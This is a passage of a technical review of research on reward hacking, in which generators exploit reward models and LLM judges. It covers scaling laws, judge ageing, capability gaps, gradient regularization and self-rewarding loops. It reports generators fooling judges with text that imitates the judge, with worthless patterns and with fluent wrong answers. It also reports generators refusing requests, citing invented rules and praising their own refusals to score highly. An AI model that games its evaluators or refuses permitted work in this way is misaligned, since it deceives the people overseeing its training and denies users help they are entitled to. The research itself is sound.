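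The researchers attribute most of the decline, and hence β, to answers unlike any the judge saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training examples, the judge may learn to reward length itself. Optimization then produces answers so long that this rule no longer holds. β falls as judges get larger, which the researchers interpret as a sign that larger judges are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

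The same decline occurs without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the generator directly on comparisons. When GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

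### How small the judge can be

The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the judge's size. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger judge came from a smaller β. The smallest judge in the analysis had 1/400 as many parameters as the generator. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller judges, which ranked answers hardly better than chance, but excluded them because they did not fit the trend. Judges in this setup therefore had a minimum useful size, but it was a tiny fraction of the generator's size.

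The small judge only had to imitate labels from a gold-standard model five times as large as the generator. The experiment therefore measures how much good supervision a small network can retain, not whether the source of those judgments can be 400 times weaker than the generator. Human labels would also contain people's own mistakes, and Gao and colleagues name this difference as the main limitation of their setup.

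Parameter count may not matter in itself, even for the imitation. The researchers suspected that two judges with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if they differed in size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

### How much the quantity of data matters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), judges of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did noticeably better than chance. Showing a judge the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, while 8,000 different ones made a clear difference. Larger judges improved faster after reaching the 2,000-comparison threshold but did not reach it much sooner. In a footnote to a version from a year earlier, Gao and colleagues warned that this last result contradicted other internal findings and might be peculiar to their setup.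 In the 2023 version, they kept the warning about the setup but dropped the mention of internal findings.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The bound comes from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Comparisons give a judge no information about answers that weren't compared, so the most it can do is find the best of those that were. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit applies to a judge of any size. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain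 by only about 40%.

Real reward models do learn about new answers from similar ones, so Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter gold standard, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and answers from a 4-billion-parameter generator. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest judge. A plain logarithm fitted that judge's scores almost as well. The predicted curve still fitted, though slightly less closely, when noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments covered only best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, so the formula remains untested in actual training.

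Developers can use this result to set K. They waste useful information in the comparisons if K is much smaller than log M, and the generator moves beyond what the comparisons can support if K is much larger.

### A larger generator did not overoptimize more

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable generator finds a judge's mistakes sooner by replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion, while keeping the judge at 12 million. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both generators, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was nearly the same. The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The results were similar with a judge of 3 billion parameters.

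Increasing the generator from 100 to 500 times the judge's size hardly changed overoptimization. Within this range, how well the judge had learned the gold standard mattered much more than the ratio of sizes. This is encouraging for weak judges, but it rests on only two generator sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and cautioned that the scaling laws might break down once models could. Current generators are far more capable, so the result is a poor basis for predicting how they would behave with a small judge.

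The KL penalty offered little protection in these experiments. It stopped the generator earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given KL distance. The researchers suspected that this finding depended on their training settings.

### Judges age as generators improve

Another way to delay the peak is to collect fresh judgments on the generator's new answers and retrain the judge. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new judge. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)), and the sum is

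R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Retraining therefore adds β × d × log k to the final score. Gao and colleagues calculated this but did not test it, and they expected it to fail when the rounds became too short. The calculation also assumes that someone can still judge the new answers accurately. Their 6-billion-parameter gold-standard model could supply labels in every round, but people may not be able to once the generator surpasses them.

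In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a judge that isn't retrained. They divided language models into a mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. The judges were language models of 8 and 24 billion parameters, fine-tuned to tell the right answer from the wrong one in a pair. Both answers came from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

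Three judges trained on the older group's answers were all less accurate on the newer group's answers, whichever of three training methods was used. Accuracy, corrected for a judge's bias toward the first or second answer, fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers than judges trained on the older ones. The table gives the results for one training method, direct preference optimization.

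| Judge | Change from older to newer answers | Advantage of a judge trained on newer answers | Remaining advantage once the old judge is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | +0.7 |

The second column may overstate ageing, because some of the drop could come from harder questions. Singh and colleagues kept only questions that a generator sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which removed many questions that were easy for the newer models and many that were hard for the older ones. The third column is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same test. The last column shows that updating the old judge with newer answers recovers much or all of the advantage, so developers don't need to start from scratch.

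The newly trained judges did nearly as well on the older group's answers as judges trained on those answers, scoring from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Unfamiliar questions often hurt the judges more than unfamiliar answers did, with losses of up to 10.2 points. Singh and colleagues did not train generators against these judges, so the study doesn't show how many points a judge can lose before training fails. The correct labels also came from known answers, which a developer wouldn't have for the tasks where judges matter most.

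### When accurate rankings are not enough

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) argues that even if the judge never makes a mistake, a generator can still end up far from its best, because a ranking doesn't record how much better one answer is than another.

The argument assumes that a pretrained model has a fixed set of strategies for answering. Training cannot add a strategy and only changes which one the model uses for which prompt. The model cannot tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for some prompts that would be better answered with different ones. The argument also assumes an ideal judge, which ranks the answers from any two strategies on any prompt without error, as often as asked.

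In this example, three prompts look alike to the model, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The values below are invented, but the structure follows an example by Zhao and colleagues.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

Strategy C is best on average, though it doesn't rank first on any prompt. Standard RLHF in effect scores strategies by their rank on each prompt, giving two points for first place, one for second and none for last. A therefore wins with four points, ahead of C with three and B with two.

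A better algorithm could not solve the problem. If strategy C scored 0.1 on every prompt, all the rankings would stay the same, but A would be by far the best choice. An algorithm given only rankings cannot tell this case from the original one, so whichever strategy it chooses is wrong in one of them.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from rankings, there is some measure of quality on which the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The theorem requires far more possible prompts than the model has strategies or internal distinctions between prompts. This worst-case result proves that bad cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

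A common reply is that real judges are inconsistent, and their inconsistency reveals the missing information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of times a judge prefers one answer to another gives the difference in their quality. Earlier work showed that training can find the best model if judges follow this formula exactly, but Zhao and colleagues answer that developers cannot verify that they do. They also prove a similar impossibility for a version of the formula in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two qualities instead of their difference.

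Their practical example is backtracking, in which a model rechecks its work and changes course. Backtracking often wastes time on a single problem but can correct a wrong answer, which makes it a compromise like strategy C. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs.

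This confirms that backtracking is penalised, but not that the penalty harms training. Every pair contained two correct answers, which leaves out cases where backtracking helps because the direct answer is wrong. A judge that rewarded correctness would favour backtracking in those cases, and the effect of training would depend on how often they arose. The researchers did not test this by training a generator on these preferences.

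They suggest telling judges to declare a tie unless one answer is much better, which works where a rough division into good and bad is enough. Adding a few scores to the rankings is a more general remedy. An existing result from voting theory shows that the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of scored answers grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In the example, a rough score for one of strategy C's answers would distinguish the two cases, even if it came from a judge much less capable than the one that produced the perfect rankings.

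## Language models as judges in reinforcement learning

Developers can give an existing language model written instructions on what to reward and have it judge the generator's answers, instead of training a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A company training a new model can usually use its previous one as the judge, and it expects the new model to soon outperform that judge.

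Generators learn to hack language-model judges, and there are two explanations for how soon this happens. One is that it depends on the gap in capability between generator and judge, because a more capable generator finds mistakes that the judge cannot detect. Developers would then need a better judge for every better generator. The other is that it depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how capable the generator is, in which case one good judge could serve several generations of generators.

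### The evidence for the gap account

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the gap account bluntly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They mainly study debate, in which a second model criticises each answer, but they also trained a generator without a critic, and those runs are relevant to the gap.

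The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer and voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The judge got about 66% of the problems right when it solved them itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

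Training against this weaker judge improved the generator at first. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge's accuracy, compared with 77.3% for a generator rewarded for correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward from the judge kept rising. The generator had learned to add comments that imitated the judge's voice, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

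Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The generator hacked the weakened judge faster. This result fits the gap account and the judge account equally well, because weakening a judge both widens the gap and lowers the judge's quality. Both experiments used the same generator, so separating the two accounts requires an experiment that changes the generator and keeps the judge the same.

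In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the work, team members Brown-Cohen and Kenton make a stronger claim. They suggest that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed judge, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training prevents it. If they are right, narrowing the gap between judge and model only delays judge hacking.

### Changing the generator and keeping the judge

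Wang ran the missing comparison on a small scale. The two generators were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out school mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. Wang trained both generators with each of four judges: Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model of 3 billion. Three more judges were used only with the smaller generator, and a judge of 0.6 billion parameters only with the larger one. Wang ran each of the twelve pairings two to four times.

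A judge saw the problem and the solution and had to say whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first. The reward came from the probability the judge gave to "Yes" relative to "No". Training used no KL penalty.

For each pairing, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, and then tracked the false-positive rate at that threshold. The fooled fraction is the share of the possible increase in false positives that has already happened:

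h = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, h is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Wang recorded the onset of judge hacking as the step at which h reached a threshold and stayed there, and its depth as the average h between steps 101 and 150. The table uses an onset threshold of 0.3, and each cell gives the smaller generator's result first and the larger generator's second.

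| Judge | Initial AUC | Onset (steps) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 / 0.677 | 14.0 / 17.0 | 0.975 / 0.965 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 / 0.697 | 18.7 / 34.4 | 0.834 / 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 / 0.808 | 17.4 / 22.5 | 0.816 / 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 / 0.873 | 49.4 / 44.8 | 0.374 / 0.414 |

With three of the four judges, the larger, more capable generator took longer to fool the judge and fooled it less deeply, the opposite of what the gap account predicts. The exception is the 7B judge, where the differences at this threshold are small, and the difference in depth disappears once Wang corrects for right answers that the scoring program had misread. At a stricter threshold of 0.5, the larger generator fooled the 7B judge much sooner, after about 90 steps instead of 192. Wang gives this little weight because hacking of that judge levelled off just below 0.5, so small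 fluctuations determine when a run crosses the threshold.

Changing the judge made a larger difference. With the smaller generator, replacing the 1.5B Qwen judge with the 7B one delayed onset from 14 steps to 49 and reduced the depth from 0.975 to 0.374. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a larger reward model helped, while a larger generator made little difference.

Wang also chose in advance two comparisons for which the two accounts predict opposite results. By Wang's log-odds measure, which compares the judge's AUC with the generator's accuracy, the judges here were ahead of their generators. In the first comparison, the 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller generator, while the 7B judge had a lead of only 1.49 over the larger one. The gap account therefore predicts that the generator should take at least as long to reach the 0.5 threshold with the 3B judge as with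 the 7B judge. Instead, it reached the threshold 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge, and the final depth was 0.40 higher. The second comparison, between the 1.5B judge with the smaller generator and the 3B judge with the larger one, gave a similar result. The 1.5B judge had the larger lead, but onset came about twice as soon.

Across all twelve pairings, Wang calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and compare only the order of the values.

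| | With the judge's AUC | With the judge's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of hacking | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Steps to onset | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Only the correlation between depth and AUC is clearly different from zero, which favours the judge account. However, the difference between the two correlations for depth is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so twelve pairings are too few to distinguish the accounts statistically. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairings as independent although many share a judge or a generator.

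All four judges in the table had a lower AUC on the larger generator's answers than on the smaller one's, which is another reason for caution. AUC in this study therefore depends partly on the generator, and a capability gap could worsen hacking by lowering the judge's AUC. If so, the two accounts describe different stages of the same process, in which a better generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot, the judge's AUC drops, and the lower AUC leads to deeper hacking. The drop was small here, between 0.01 and 0.07, perhaps because both generators were weak.

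AUC is also an incomplete measure of a judge. The judge with 0.6 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.702 on the larger generator's answers, about the same as the Llama judge's 0.697, yet the generator fooled it more deeply and after 18 steps, compared with 34 for the Llama judge. A judge's size is even less informative. With the smaller generator, the depth was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge.

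### What the judges rewarded

In one problem from the training set, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the strongest in the study for this generator, scored the solution 0.82 and accepted it.

That answer is typical. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 accepted answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. In 127 of them, the first error was a faulty plan, such as a missing step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and in 28 the generator had misread a quantity. Most were fluent, confidently worded and of ordinary length, so they would not look suspicious to someone who did not redo the calculation.

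Wang detected no improvement in any of the twelve pairings, even when the judge had sixteen times as many parameters as the generator. Average held-out accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points at any evaluation, and Wang could not distinguish even the largest gain from chance. With the 7B judge, accuracy ended where it started, and with weaker judges it usually fell, in the worst case from 33% to 2%. Kenton and colleagues' judge did better, at least until the peak, even though it was less capable than its generator. Unlike Wang's judges, it could reason before voting. This may explain more of the difference in results than the capability gap between judge and generator does, although the models and tasks also differed.

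When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger generator gained 5.4 percentage points (1.3 to 9.6), so the training recipe was not at fault for that model. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance. Its flat accuracy under the stronger judges may be due more to the recipe or the generator than to the judges, but the steep falls under the weakest judges need another explanation.

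### Sampling sharpening

With the 3B Qwen judge, the larger generator's accuracy on its training problems rose from 51% to a peak of 74%, but its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. Most of the rise in training accuracy came from sampling sharpening, in which a generator becomes more consistent without finding better answers.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. During training it usually samples words according to those probabilities, so its answers vary. Wang's held-out tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Suppose a generator reaches the right answer to a problem in 40% of its samples, spreads the rest over several wrong answers, and gives the right answer under greedy decoding. If training raises the right answer's share to 90%, sampled accuracy more than doubles, but greedy accuracy on that problem stays at 100%.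 On problems where the most common answer is wrong, sharpening the probabilities towards it makes the generator give that wrong answer more often.

Wang tested for sharpening after 50 steps by measuring sampled and greedy accuracy on the same held-out problems. With the 3B judge, the larger generator's sampled accuracy had risen by 23 points and its greedy accuracy by 3.5 (interval −2.4 to 9.4). The smaller generator's had risen by 13 and 0.4 points. Most of the increase in sampled accuracy came from problems that greedy decoding had solved before training. The generators rewarded for correct answers showed the same pattern at step 50, so sharpening is not a sign of judge hacking. But because of sharpening, a rise in sampled accuracy is not evidence that a judge has taught the generator anything new. Greedy accuracy is the better test, though sharpening has some value if users receive sampled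 answers.

### How far Wang's results reach

The study is a preprint by one author, Wang. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang checked the figures and takes responsibility for the content. Wang discloses that some of the measures, including the depth of hacking, were added after the first results were in. The generators were tiny by current standards, and all the experiments used one set of school problems and one judge prompt.

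The most important limitation is that only one of the twelve pairings used a judge smaller than its generator. That judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved almost as many problems as its generator, so it was hardly less capable, and it came from a different model family. The generator fooled it no sooner than it fooled the 1.5B judge, but the depth was already so close to the maximum with the 1.5B judge that it could barely have been worse. Wang's results therefore count against the gap account when the judge is stronger than the generator, but they provide little evidence about weaker judges, which were the subject of Kenton and colleagues' claim.

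### Fooling a judge stronger than the generator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that a sufficiently capable judge is safe, even if judge quality matters most. The study used general requests, such as writing tasks, that have no answer key. Its gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which scored answers from 0 to 9.

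The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on gpt-oss-120b's scores and used them as judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used each judge to train generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

Every generator trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking the judge. Larger judges generally delayed the hacking and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent hacking, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

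This apparent success was misleading. In more than a hundred outputs the researchers inspected from a Llama-3.1-8B generator trained by the 4B reasoning judge, the generator refused the user's request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high scores, even though its instructions warned against attempts to manipulate the score. The researchers tried several more specific warnings without success.

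The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%). It scored only 39.1% on the harder general prompts, but a second Llama generator, which also relied on deceptive text and was trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on them, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. The other two generators did less well on the benchmark, which the researchers attributed to differences between the starting models.

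So a judge much stronger than the generator can still accept answers that no user would want, and a small gap between the two is no guarantee either. The result also weakens a method on which much of this research depends. Gao and colleagues used a large model's scores as a substitute for true quality, but here a model used in that way gave high scores to bad answers. A graph of gold scores would have shown steady improvement, and a run that stopped at 500 steps would have missed the rapid rise that revealed the problem.

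The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers also did not predict how they would behave in training. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Generator's final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | low |
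| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | high |

The scoring guides in the second row were lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request. They gave the 14B judge the highest agreement in the table, but its generator still hacked it. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point, yet only the one that had imitated the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, produced a high gold score. It may also have picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so that the same answers deceived both judges. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would account for both the high scores and the poor answers.

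Judges that reasoned longer were harder to hack. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge, which reasoned for about 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or parts of words) before giving a score. Generators exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely, and the one with the longest reasoning led to the highest gold scores on average. Given what those scores rewarded, this shows that more reasoning brings a small judge closer to the model it imitates, which helps only if that model is a good judge.

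### Which mistakes a generator finds

Every judge has blind spots, and a generator exploits only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether one can predict which ones. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The judges were given the correct answer to compare with the generator's, which should make judging easier.

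They predicted that the first pattern a generator exploits is the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = how often the generator writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Training can reinforce a mistake only if the generator makes it and the judge rewards it. Suppose a judge accepts mistake A 90% of the time and mistake B 60% of the time, but the generator makes A in 0.3% of its answers and B in 4%. In a training step with 256 answers, the judge would reward A about 0.7 times and B about 6 times on average, so B should become widespread first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

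An untrained generator rarely writes such patterns. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 in about 175,000 answers from their generator, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then trained it against seven different judges in 36 main runs, and it learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of those runs. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern it would exploit first in all 12, while the judge's false-positive rate alone did so in six. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors made opposite predictions, and exposure was right in all six.

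By this account, the risk depends on the specific pairing of generator and judge, and can't be predicted from the judge's quality or the capability gap alone. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and classified answers more accurately (97.9% correct against 93.3%). Yet on hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%.

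General capability did not protect judges against these patterns either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model from 2026, accepted a single opening brace as the correct answer on 85% of problems. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built only to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no generator exploited it.

The difficulty of the problems mattered as well. The generator exploited its judge only on problems that it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training, and never on problems it had solved five to seven times. The way GRPO turns rewards into training signals explains at least part of this. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets a signal of

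√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

When the judge accepts 20% of answers, the training signal for an accepted answer is 1.9, and when it accepts 64%, the signal is 0.7. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, correct answers earn rewards too, so training reinforces the worthless one less. Judge hacking in these runs therefore depended on the generator being too weak for its tasks, which is a different danger from a generator being much stronger than its judge.

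Exposure predicts only which pattern leads at the start, and in several runs a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first. The experiments also covered only one small generator and patterns that the researchers had planted. A capable generator may find mistakes that nobody has listed, such as the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and a developer cannot calculate a pattern's exposure without knowing what to look for.

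### Changing the training method

The same judge can train a generator well or badly, depending on how the developer uses it. Kenton and colleagues tried two changes that made training worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the generator hacked the judge faster, since the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. When the generator had to present its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

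A more successful change comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point, whether or not the judge is reliable there. Gradient regularization instead keeps it away from places where the reward changes abruptly. The gradient describes how steeply the average reward rises as training changes the generator's parameters, and training maximises

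average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The reasoning is that the penalty favours broad, flat peaks of reward over narrow ones. At a flat peak, small changes to the generator's answers make little difference to the judge's score. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a judge that gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers must have misjudged at least one of them. Suppose a wrong solution scores 1 out of 5, but 5 once it contains some stray brackets. The brackets have changed the score without changing the quality, creating the kind of narrow peak that the penalty discourages.

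Calculating the penalty exactly would take a lot of computation, so the researchers approximate it. They compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly in its direction, compute the gradient again and use the difference. In one experiment this lengthened each parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters because generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

They tested the method on the same collection of school problems that Wang used, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training. In the rows marked "rule", a program checked the final answer instead.

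| Generator | Reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B | judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B | rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B | rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger generator ended at 1.9%, down from 37.5% before training, even though its judge had the same number of parameters and had the answer key. With gradient regularization, the same judge brought it to 67.8%, within about eight points of the best result with the rule. When the researchers varied the judge for the smaller generator, training with a weaker judge and gradient regularization matched the result of training with a stronger judge and no gradient regularization. How strong a judge must be therefore depends partly on the training method, so any limit on the gap between judge and generator measured with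 one method may not hold for another.

Gradient regularization also helped outside mathematics. On general instructions, with a reward model as the judge, a 3B-parameter generator beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. In experiments with a 1.5B generator, the advantage of gradient regularization was greatest when the reward model was least accurate.

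The size of the gradient may also help detect hacking, because it rose as the smaller generator began to hack its judge. The theory behind the method is less secure than the results, because it treats answers as points in a continuous space, and it is unclear which text answers count as close to each other. The researchers also warn that a judge's mistake can form a flat peak. The penalty would not steer the generator away from such a mistake and might even draw the generator towards it.

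Wang's fluent wrong solutions could be such a case. Someone could reword the solution about the pictures in many ways without correcting the total of 31, and a judge that does not redo the sum would probably accept most versions. That would make the peak broad, unlike the narrow one created by stray brackets. The mathematics experiments of Ackermann and colleagues don't show whether this happens, because their judge could compare each total with the correct answer.

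## Models that judge their own answers

When one model both writes and scores the answers, the capability gap between generator and judge is zero, however it is measured, and stays zero as the model improves. But the scores contain nothing the model didn't already have, so it can improve only if judging answers is easier than writing them.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a reward model fitted to human choices holds training back, because it can't get better while the generator does. They began with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The resulting model, M1, could do both jobs. Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

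1. A separate model, which stayed unchanged, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, using written criteria such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair, unless they tied, and training made the model favour the first over the second.

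The first round used 3,964 pairs and turned M1 into M2. The second used 6,942 pairs, scored by M2, and produced M3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Benchmark score for maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Benchmark score for other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
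| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate rose by about five points in each round and had not flattened when the experiment ended. The model's judging improved by only 1.7 and then 1.3 points, after an earlier gain of 13.6 points from the human scoring examples. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

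Longer answers may explain some of the rise in the win rate, since judges often prefer them and M3's were 2.3 times as long as M1's. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves in a blind test, and their choices agreed with GPT-4's. They ran no further rounds and expected the gains to level off eventually.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separated what a model can gain from its own verdicts from everything else that changes during training. Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is

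gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the judge and J is the average true quality of a set of answers. The judge gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The gap is how much the average quality improves when the generator's answers are filtered or reweighted by the judge's scores. In self-judging, f and g are the same model.

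A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score and averages the results over prompts.

Suppose a model answers two questions and judges its own answers. On the first, 60% of its answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. On the second, 40% are right, but the model finds a wrong answer convincing, so it accepts 50% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 82% on the first question and lowers it to 31% on the second. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 56.3%, a gap of 6.3 points. The relative gap divides each question's change in accuracy by its share of wrong answers before filtering. This gives a 55% gain on the first question and a 15% loss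 on the second, which average to 20%.

If the model learns to reproduce the answers it accepted, and its acceptance rates stay the same, further rounds go as follows.

| Round | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 81.8% | 30.8% | 56.3% | +6.3 |
| 2 | 93.1% | 22.9% | 58.0% | +1.7 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 16.5% | 57.0% | −0.9 |
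| 4 | 99.2% | 11.6% | 55.4% | −1.6 |

By the third round the model has almost nothing left to gain on the first question, while its mistake on the second keeps spreading.

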